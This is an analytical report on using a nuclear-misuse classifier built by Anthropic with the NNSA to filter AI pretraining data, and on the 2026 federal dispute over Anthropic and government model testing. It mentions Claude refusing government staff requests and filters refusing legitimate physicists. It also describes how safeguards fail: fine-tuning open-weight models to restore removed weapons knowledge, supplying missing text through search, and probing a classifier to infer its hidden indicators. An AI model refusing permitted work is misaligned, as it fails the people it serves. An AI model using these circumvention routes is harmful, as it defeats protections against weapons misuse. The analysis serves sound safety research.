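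Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It groups them into seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development, but none is nuclear. Perhaps nobody made a serious attempt at nuclear misuse, or the classifier missed one. Anthropic might also have left such a case out of the public report, since it selected only notable examples and says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Real attempts are probably so rare that even an excellent classifier might go years without one to detect.

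## Could such a classifier screen pretraining data?

Before training a model, a developer could run a nuclear classifier over the pretraining data (the large body of text from which a model first learns) and remove whatever it flags. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this with the classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA, or with the NNSA's list of indicators. Anthropic describes the classifier only as a monitor of conversations with Claude and does not mention training data.

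On 19 August 2025, two days before Axios reported on the nuclear classifier, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described an Anthropic experiment that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The paper does not mention the NNSA. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites the nuclear classifier as one of the safeguards that developers put around a finished model. Rathi lists Anthropic as an affiliation, so the paper would have been a natural place to mention any other published use. Anthropic may still have run unpublished experiments.

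### A document does not reveal a purpose

The NNSA wrote its indicators for conversations. A conversation gives some evidence of the user's purpose, because a reader can see what they ask, in what order, and whether they want to understand something or make it. Even then, Axios noted, an AI provider can find it hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb.

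A document gives much less evidence of intent than a conversation does. A textbook chapter on fission is equally useful to a student, a reactor operator and a weapons effort, and its text doesn't show which of them will read it. *NukeLM* (Burke, Pazdernik et al., 2021) makes a similar point about the work of international nuclear inspectors, for whom the use, development or transfer of nuclear technology is not in itself a sign of bad intent.

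A filter therefore has to judge instead whether training on a document would make a model better able to help someone make a weapon. The text alone is not enough to determine this. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their own filter relies on a proxy, since it removes text about a subject on the assumption that this text gives a model the ability. Some influential passages may look unrelated to the subject. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

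Part of the NNSA's list would probably carry over to screening pretraining data, since entries that name a technical detail apply to journal articles as well as chat messages. Entries about how someone's questions develop would be useless for this purpose.

Errors also have different consequences. A false positive in a conversation can inconvenience a user or take up a reviewer's time, but a false positive in training data removes one document among billions and inconveniences no one. If a monitor misses one conversation, it may catch a later one, but a missed document goes into the model, and developers have no reliable way to remove what the model learned from it. A training filter should therefore flag much more readily than a chat classifier, accepting more false positives in order to miss less. The nuclear classifier had nearly the opposite balance in Anthropic's test, wrongly flagging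 nothing and missing about one concerning prompt in 20.

### Ten billion documents

Suppose a developer starts with 10 billion documents, and one in 100,000 contains something the NNSA would want to keep out. At the detection rate from Anthropic's test, the classifier would find about 94,800 of those 100,000 documents and miss 5,200. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless documents, the developer would lose 10 million of them, and fewer than 1% of the flagged documents would contain such material. Anthropic's test was too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 3.6%, which would mean losing 360 million harmless documents.

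Ten million documents is a small loss by volume, but the errors would probably fall mainly on nuclear subjects, where the loss would matter more. If the dataset contained 20 million documents about nuclear energy, medicine, history or arms control, the filter would delete about half of them.

The 5,200 missed documents may be the bigger problem, because the same fact usually appears in many places. If 50 documents contain it, and each has an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one does is

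1 − 0.948⁵⁰ ≈ 93%.

The more often a fact appears in pretraining data, the more likely a filter is to miss at least one copy, whereas a monitor has more chances to notice a user who keeps asking about weapons. A model may not learn the fact from a single surviving copy, though. In practice, misses are also likely to cluster, so some facts would survive in many copies and others in none.

Reading 10 billion documents with a capable model would be very expensive. Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet too costly to run over a whole pretraining corpus and used a much smaller model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a biology study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes the cheapest published pipeline. The researchers first searched every document for words on a blocklist, which cleared about 92% of them, and a small classifier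 then judged the rest. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training the model took, and the filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. Cost is therefore not a serious objection to a similar nuclear filter.

### How much filtering can remove

Chen and colleagues tried six ways to recognise harmful text, ranging from a list of names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules. They had no labelled documents, so they made some by having models answer harmless and harmful exam questions. The Sonnet classifier did best on this synthetic test. But when they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller model had flagged in the real corpus, the resulting filter slightly increased harmful knowledge instead of reducing it. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. The NNSA and Anthropic also tested the nuclear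 classifier on synthetic text, so a high score there is weak evidence of how it would do on scanned reports and web forums.

The smaller model worked better on its own. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Accuracy was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. Guessing would give 25%, so the margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% reduction reported in the study. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. Because even the unfiltered model scored close to chance, the result is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a frontier model.

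Rathi and Radford did not have the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens inside them. They tried the finer method because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

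In the largest model, hiding tokens reduced medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Dropping documents reduced it to the level of one trained with about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exams and lost little in biology. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for its use on frontier models.

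Filtering tokens might suit nuclear text well, since a worrying paragraph may appear in a long history of the Manhattan Project that a developer would otherwise want to keep. Rathi and Radford's labels contained errors, and they found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text and training larger models, but the models lost some other knowledge. Errors from a list that omits whole secrets would be harder to compensate for, because they would not be random.

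Their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, and learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered model. But they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model that had read almost nothing about nuclear subjects might similarly be unable to tell them apart, and so refuse every nuclear question, including a student's about reactors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Weapons design is knowledge, which favours filtering, but it is a narrow part of a broad subject that many people need.

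### Whether the removed knowledge stays out

The main attraction of filtering is that its protection may survive tampering. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on harmful text, and safeguards that developers add after pretraining often fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Models trained on filtered data resisted this far better than models with safeguards added later, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated knowledge. Their stronger filter simply dropped the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two blocklisted terms.

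The attack still needed little computing power in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, because WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. The right nuclear documents might be even harder to collect, since it takes expertise to know which papers matter.

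OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of a much larger open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It reused its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. The card does not give how much text the filters removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on attempts to make the model dangerous, says the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

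OpenAI then fine-tuned the larger model for harmful biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's "High" threshold in both areas. This result does not show how much the filter contributed, because OpenAI did not report the same test on an unfiltered version of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to a test in which one implementation of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, but it also cites the studies by Chen and O'Brien as evidence that filtering can greatly reduce a model's biological knowledge.

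In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance* worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when attackers can still fine-tune a model or give it the missing information in a prompt. O'Brien expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve."

*DETER* (2026) tries to go further by using the excluded text during pretraining to make a subject harder to learn later. A developer applying this to nuclear weapons would have to keep and repeatedly use the documents it wanted to get rid of.

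### How much of the evidence is nuclear

Almost none of these results concern nuclear text. Chen and colleagues designed their filter for all four kinds of weapon, but their harmless comparison questions covered chemistry and biology, and WMDP has no separate nuclear set. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), a safety assessment of an Amazon model, counts 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions in the parts of WMDP it used. It lists radiochemical separations among the topics, so a few questions may touch on nuclear materials.

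The clearest example of a classifier for nuclear documents is NukeLM, an older model built to help sort scientific literature. Burke and colleagues, most of them at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another Department of Energy laboratory, built it in 2021. They trained an existing language model further on about 1.5 million research abstracts from a Department of Energy database, then taught it to recognise abstracts about the nuclear fuel cycle, such as those on reactors, fuels and waste. They took the labels from the database's own subject categories, which they matched to a list of production steps from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

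NukeLM found 80% of the fuel-cycle abstracts, and 83% of the abstracts it flagged were correct matches. About 12% of the 198,564 abstracts in the fine-tuning set were about the fuel cycle. If the test set had the same mix, NukeLM wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the other abstracts. The false-positive rate on ordinary pretraining data would probably be lower, because most web pages would be easier to rule out than abstracts from an energy database.

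NukeLM identifies text about nuclear topics, which are mostly civilian. It would flag a paper on reactor waste, but it was not trained to identify whether a paper would help someone make a weapon. It does show that researchers can build a useful nuclear topic filter without secret information, because public catalogue labels were enough to train it.

| Work | Text that the system targeted | What the researchers tested | Nuclear share |
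|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Text about all four kinds of weapon | WMDP questions, plus harmless subjects | Part of the target, with no separate nuclear result |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology with possible weapons uses | Biology questions, plus general knowledge | None |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Harmful text, especially on biosecurity | Biology, chemistry and hacking | Part of the filter, in unknown proportion |
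| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Medicine, biology and other subjects | None |
| Burke and colleagues | Fuel-cycle research, to sort and not to remove | Subject labels on research abstracts | All of it, by subject only |

### The flagged documents would be a secret in themselves

The documents removed by a working filter form a collection of the public documents most relevant to making a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem in biology and withheld the documents they had filtered out, "in an abundance of caution". But they released their filtering code, and their original corpus is available online, so a determined reader could probably reconstruct much of what they withheld.

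In the nuclear case, the collection might fall under the government's rules on classification by compilation, even if every document in it was public. A better filter would make the collection more dangerous to hold, because a larger share of it would be sensitive. With the figures assumed above, 94,800 sensitive documents would be mixed with 10 million harmless ones, so the collection would be of little help in finding them. If a second check cleared 99.9% of the wrong flags, only about 10,000 harmless documents would remain, and about 90% of the collection would be sensitive.

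Filtering individual passages would make the problem worse. A record of which tokens the filter hid would point to the flagged passages in every document, much like the note "Check out paragraph 3", which the Department of Energy forbids.

A developer could delete the flagged documents immediately, but anyone with both the original corpus and the filtered one could compare them to recover what was removed. Anyone who obtained the classifier could also run it over a fresh copy of the web to find such documents. The developer could make the comparison less revealing by deleting harmless documents as decoys. Decoys on other subjects would be easy to rule out, so they would have to be nuclear documents, and the model would lose more legitimate nuclear knowledge.

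Someone also has to check the text that the filter flags. Chen and colleagues read samples of their flagged text and judged that the filter had found the right material. Engineers without clearances could check only whether a nuclear document was on the right subject. A cleared specialist reading 10,000 flagged documents at ten minutes each would need about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. The specialist could label them only by subject, because the department's ban on confirming technical accuracy would also apply.

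Some biological data is easier to screen because it can be excluded by category. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. They didn't need experts to judge each sequence. Nuclear documents have no comparable label to separate the ones that matter from the rest.

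### General physics and search tools

Even a perfect filter would leave in general physics, and a model might work out the missing information from that. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether models can develop dangerous abilities from harmless text that passed a filter, and cites research suggesting that models can infer general knowledge from facts scattered across their training data. The physicists of the Nth Country Experiment did something similar, though it took them about three years. Removing the physics as well would make the model useless to students and engineers long before it made weapons work impossible.

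Rathi and Radford raise a related doubt about their own results. In their experiments, filtering became more effective as models got larger, but a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter missed, or from a handful of examples it found with a search tool. They argue that filtering would still help, because a model that has to work something out writes a long chain of reasoning, which gives a classifier more to detect. That benefit doesn't extend to a model running on someone's own computer, where the developer can't see the reasoning.

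Search tools are the more immediate problem. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with the supplied abstracts. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web, so its users may not need to supply the missing text themselves.

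O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for information gains little from a model that does the searching. This is less reassuring for nuclear information, because OpenAI's testers found in 2023 that GPT-4 helped mainly by finding obscure public material quickly. However, the abstract test gave the model the right passage, and nobody has shown that a filtered model could search for the right material or recognise a useful paper.

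### The case for trying

The argument for filtering is strongest for open-weight models. The nuclear classifier monitors conversations on Anthropic's servers, so it cannot monitor the use of a downloaded model. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post on the study, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where people reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. Filtering happens before release and needs no cooperation from whoever runs the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls it one of the most durable defences but warns developers not to rely on it alone.

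Closed models could benefit too. Filtering would limit what someone could learn by stealing a model's weights or getting past its safeguards. It also doesn't require reading anyone's messages. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one, made by training the filtered model further on the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a separate database instead. Either arrangement could work for nuclear engineers.

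O'Brien and colleagues also have a theory that supports nuclear filtering. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, and O'Brien's group thinks this happens because toxicity is a tendency that doesn't require precise knowledge. They argue that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents should remove it. Much of what a weapon designer needs is presumably knowledge of this kind. The theory does not cover know-how that a model could derive, and nobody has tested it on nuclear text.

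These arguments seem good enough to justify an experiment, but not yet a requirement on developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments with pretraining data are expensive, error-prone and slow. An experiment in screening nuclear content would also need a way to measure success, and no public test of nuclear weapons knowledge comparable to WMDP exists.

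### An experiment that would decide it

A first stage could avoid secrets. Researchers could remove civilian reactor engineering and try to keep nuclear medicine and general physics, much as Rathi and Radford removed medicine and kept biology. They would train pairs of models, one filtered and one unfiltered, at several sizes on the same amount of text. They would then fine-tune each filtered model on reactor texts and measure how much computation it needs to match its unfiltered twin, as in the protein study. The results would indicate whether a filter can separate nuclear engineering from physics, and whether the gap between the models grows or shrinks with scale.

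The second stage would need the NNSA. One filter could follow the Department of Energy's public rules on which subjects are sensitive, and another the indicator list. Cleared specialists would question the models in a secure environment, first without tools, then with a search engine, and then after fine-tuning on open literature. A comparison group with a search engine but no model would show whether the models helped. The NNSA could keep the questions and answers secret and publish only the differences between the models.

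If the filter based on the indicator list did no better than the one based on public rules, developers would have no reason to ask for the list for filtering. If a search engine restored nearly all the knowledge that filtering removed, filtering would protect only against people working offline. If a gap between filtered and unfiltered models remained even with search, and widened with model size, developers would have a strong reason to filter before releasing open weights, and could weigh the benefit against the nuclear knowledge lost to students and engineers.

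The second stage would take a lot of computing, because the unfiltered model has to know enough for filtering to make a difference. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time, and a full experiment would need several models of roughly that size. The first stage would take much less. O'Brien and colleagues got a clear result in biology from models with 6.9 billion parameters.

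## The 2026 federal ban on Anthropic and who tests models now

An experiment like that would need the NNSA and an AI developer to work together for months, and no statute requires either to do so. Anthropic chose to hand over its models in 2024, and the NNSA chose to test them. In 2026 the government backed out because of a dispute between Anthropic and a different department. The more obvious risk of voluntary testing is that a company will back out when a bad result threatens a product.

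### The dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that no supplier would have a veto over the department.

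Nuclear weapons came up in the dispute only as a hypothetical. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the two sides clashed over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" all use of Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

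According to the court record, a Pentagon agency had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance before the dispute, after 18 months of vetting. A company needs some cleared employees to hold this clearance, so a few people at Anthropic may have seen more of the NNSA's findings than the engineers who built the classifier. But a military clearance does not in itself give access to Restricted Data.

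### What the NNSA stopped

A week after the order, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem about the Department of Energy's review of its Anthropic contracts but did not specifically mention the classifier or the red teaming.

The agency had gone further than a review. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in the days after Trump's post the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" on NNSA-funded projects that used Anthropic's AI, and it sent Anthropic "stop-work" orders. Agencies send stop-work orders to contractors, so the company was evidently doing some paid work for the NNSA. The court's summary does not name the projects, which could have been the classifier, the red teaming, or something unrelated to safety, such as software for laboratory staff.

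Taken literally, the instruction to pause covered the red teaming, since nobody can test Claude without running it. Neither Trump's order nor the NNSA's instruction, as the court quotes them, made an exception for testing. This is odd, because the fear that a supplier might sabotage its software is a reason not to rely on it, but if anything makes testing more important. Members of the public could still ask Claude about nuclear weapons during the pause.

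The department also had ordinary uses for Claude. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* mentions that the Idaho National Laboratory, which specialises in nuclear energy, was trying it out for coding and other tasks. If the ban had affected only work like that, the department could have switched to another company's model. But testing a competitor's model would not show whether Claude helps someone build a weapon.

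In the same article, Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the ban "chills private companies' ability to engage frankly with the government". Givens was talking about terms of use, but her point also applies to testing. A company that lets weapons experts search its model for dangerous knowledge has to trust that the government will not use the results against it in an unrelated dispute.

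### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The California case also covered Trump's order and the agencies that carried it out, including the Department of Energy.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred the agencies from enforcing Trump's order or any action they had taken in response to it (*Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2026). The injunction took effect a week later, so the NNSA's instructions had legal force for about a month. Lin added that the injunction restored the earlier situation and did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

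On 27 August, the day Trump's six-month phase-out would have ended, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a chance to respond first. The government's only written justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum, dated after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it, which the government later stopped arguing.

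Lin found the instructions of several agencies unlawful, including the Energy Department's. The government had described those instructions as "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional AI models. Lin rejected this because the agencies had cut ties within hours or days and had said they were following the president. She ruled in favour of several other departments, including Commerce, because they had taken only interim steps. CAISI, the government's main tester of commercial models, is part of Commerce.

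On 25 September, a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the panel did not need proof that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery, because it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

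On that reading, the designation requires no evidence of bad intent, and Anthropic argues that the law would then presumptively cover every government contractor. Anthropic may be overstating this, because the panel also relied on the company's stated limits and on cases in which Claude had refused government requests. One such case was probably in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic had meant to obstruct them.

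This part of the ruling is the most relevant to nuclear filters. A classifier that blocked conversations would sometimes refuse a legitimate request from a government physicist, and a company might now fear that a court would count that against it. The simplest precaution is to give government customers a version without the filters. Anthropic already does something similar with Claude Gov, its model for national security users. Lin describes a monitor in Claude Gov that records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

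The litigation was still open in late November 2026. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government urged it to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed against the March injunction, but the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit case is over, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case page, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

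MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of defence contract work. The NNSA belongs to the Department of Energy, so the ruling does not by itself stop the agency from testing Claude. It could still complicate testing indirectly, because the weapons laboratories also do work for the Pentagon and would have to keep Claude out of that work.

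### Whether nuclear testing of Claude resumed

It is not publicly known whether the NNSA has tested Claude since March 2026. The injunction has allowed it to since early April. Lin wrote in August that the agencies had complied with the injunction for more than five months, so the NNSA has presumably withdrawn its instructions to pause. That would not by itself have restarted the tests, because either side could lawfully let the partnership lapse.

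The government's other dealings with Anthropic suggest that it was politically possible for the NNSA to resume work with the company. In April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Lin said this was hard to reconcile with believing the company was a saboteur.

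Anthropic's later system cards omit nuclear weapons, but this is inconclusive because the company's February risk report had already left them out of its categories.

The NNSA may also still have the older models. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot view, change or switch off a model once it has delivered it to the Pentagon's systems, and the same is probably true of the copies in the NNSA's secure environment. The agency could in principle keep testing those copies without the company's help. It would learn less from them over time, because Anthropic trains each new Claude separately and the NNSA depends on the company to supply it.

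### Testing and use elsewhere in government

Several other arrangements give government specialists access to advanced models, but most cover non-nuclear risks or let the specialists use a model for their own work.

| Arrangement | What the specialists do | Is nuclear risk tested? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Test models for national security risks | Unclear |
| OpenAI and the weapons laboratories | Use models for research | No public sign of it |
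| Intelligence agencies and Mythos | Use the model to find flaws in government computers | No |
| June 2026 executive order | Measure models' hacking ability before release | Apparently not |
| NNSA's classified cloud | Design, simulate and analyse data | No public sign of it |

CAISI took over the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it replaced the AI Safety Institute, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Biden memorandum kept nuclear risk out of the institute's remit, but the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that CAISI may ask some nuclear questions, perhaps only unclassified ones.

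CAISI seems to have kept working with Anthropic during the dispute. *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (Rajan, 2026), a Reuters story, relays a mid-April Politico report that CAISI was testing how well Mythos could hack. Reuters could not confirm the report. The tests were probably lawful because Lin's injunction had by then been in force for nearly two weeks, though Politico described them as sidestepping the ban.

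The intelligence agencies instead used Mythos as the tester, to look for weaknesses in classified government computers. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), Senator Mark Warner said the model broke into almost all of those systems within hours. An unnamed official said Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but did not necessarily exploit them in that time. Under either account, the exercise shows that an agency could run an Anthropic model in a highly sensitive setting during the litigation.

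OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the weapons laboratories also concerns the use of models. In its safety review, as Engadget describes it, OpenAI researchers with security clearances check on the laboratories, the reverse of the NNSA's work with Anthropic. Those researchers could spot a worrying answer about weapons, but the agreement, as OpenAI described it, doesn't call for the laboratories to look for one.

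Scientists who use a model every day for weapons research may learn more about its nuclear abilities than testers do in a few sessions, because they have real problems to solve and can recognize a good answer. But someone would have to collect their observations and tell the developer, and the rules against commenting on technical accuracy would limit that feedback.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, after calling off the signing of an earlier version because he did not want to slow innovation. Under the order, the government asks developers for access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI submitted its Astra model, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the process "productive", according to CBS News. The framework for these reviews remains unpublished.

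The order, as publicly described, appears to focus on hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order sets up classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities, and that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers are then asked to submit those models. A model could therefore know a lot about weapons physics but fall outside the order because it was poor at hacking. This may be rare, since strong models tend to be strong at many things. Even so, the 30 days would go to cyber tests unless the unpublished framework adds others.

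In the same article, Mingyan Liu objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities and no financial stake in the companies assess the standards. The weapons laboratories are centres of this kind, though Liu does not name them. The NNSA's nuclear tests have the same weakness, and an outside check on them would be harder to arrange because so few qualified people work elsewhere.

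Ten days after signing the order, the administration directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing that it did not have to rely on voluntary cooperation. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for all customers. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* describes the measure as an export control, prompted by concern that people could get around the models' security restrictions. The government lifted it a few weeks later, after the two sides agreed on guardrails.

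The government can force a model off the market quickly, but it needs the developer's consent to review one before release. If the NNSA found that a model already on sale was giving real help with a nuclear weapon, an export control might be faster than asking the developer to fix it. A company that expected such a control might be less willing to submit its models for review.

### A cloud for Restricted Data

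On 30 June the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, built with Amazon Web Services, for data that are both Secret and Restricted Data. The agency calls it the first cloud environment with "enterprise authorization" (agency-wide approval) for such data. The service will let the laboratories and the plants that make weapon parts share design tools and simulations. It will also host the NNSA's part of the Genesis Mission, a programme that Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The NNSA did not mention testing models for nuclear risk in the announcement.

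When NNSA staff questioned Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, they used a Top Secret cloud, but no cloud yet had agency-wide approval for Restricted Data. Unless the pilot had special permission, the testers presumably had to keep Restricted Data out of their questions, so they could judge whether an answer came close to a secret but could not enter a classified detail to see how the model responded. The new service might allow that, up to the Secret level, if the NNSA approved a model to run there.

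In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, Brandon Williams, who now heads the NNSA, explains why the agency wants such a service. He recalls that for 30 years the agency was the world's leading customer for high-performance computing because it needed to model thermonuclear explosions. In AI, however, private companies spend far more than the government does. "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace," he said.

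Williams was talking about buying technology, but the change also weakens the NNSA's position as a tester. A supercomputer maker that depended on the agency's orders had good reason to accept its conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money elsewhere, so the agency cannot count on its purchases to get access to their models for nuclear testing.

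## Plans to share the classifier with other developers

The NNSA cannot require AI companies to submit their models to it, but a company that has worked with the agency can share some of what it learned with others. Anthropic proposed doing this in its August 2025 post introducing the nuclear classifier.

### What Anthropic offered

Anthropic wrote that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers. It also wrote that it was making "these resources" available to other leading AI companies that wanted similar safeguards, but did not list the resources. It hoped any AI developer could use the partnership as a blueprint for building such safeguards with the NNSA.

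These offers commit Anthropic to very different amounts of work. It could share an approach by giving a talk, whereas "resources" might mean anything from a written guide to the classifier itself. The blueprint depends on the NNSA, which would have to find staff for each new developer, and Anthropic could not promise that. The offers also reach different companies. Axios names Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as Anthropic's partners in the Forum, but not xAI or any small developer.

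In October 2025 Marina Favaro, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told Gault that the company hoped the classifier would become a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic's announcement does not include a written specification or a test of whether a product meets it, both of which a standard usually has.

### What there is to share

Anthropic and the NNSA have four things that another developer might want.

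| Item | Who controls it | What a recipient would need |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator list | The NNSA, which wrote it | The NNSA's permission, and staff and systems able to protect it |
| Synthetic prompts | Anthropic, though it generated them from the NNSA's examples | Probably permission from both, and a classifier to test |
| Method | Anthropic, which has published an outline | A list of indicators, from the NNSA or another source |
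| Trained classifier | Anthropic, though the NNSA might object to what it reveals | Computers to run it, and examples from its own traffic to set the cutoff |

The method is the easiest part to share, but it is the least useful on its own. Without the list, it is ordinary classifier development, which other developers know how to do.

The synthetic prompts might be the best thing to share first. If several companies ran their own filters on the same prompts, they could compare results without exchanging code or user data. Part of the set would have to stay private, because a company that trained its filter on the prompts could no longer use them as a fair test.

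Whether Anthropic could share the classifier depends on how the company built it. A small model trained on examples is a file that Anthropic could send to another company. If the classifier is instead a general model following written instructions drawn from the list, sharing it would reveal most of the list. Anthropic could also run the classifier as a service, but its competitors would then have to send it their users' conversations.

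A recipient that never saw the list could still learn something about it by running thousands of prompts through the classifier and noting which ones it flagged. The NNSA would therefore probably want to vet anyone who received a copy.

### Signs of uptake

The Frontier Model Forum has a programme on nuclear risk, which its page *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes as an effort to agree on threats, tests and safeguards. The page links to the Axios article about the classifier but does not describe any shared tool. The Forum publishes the programme's material only after experts have reviewed it, because it could help or attract people who intend harm. Anthropic may therefore have briefed the other members, or given them the prompts, without outsiders hearing of it.

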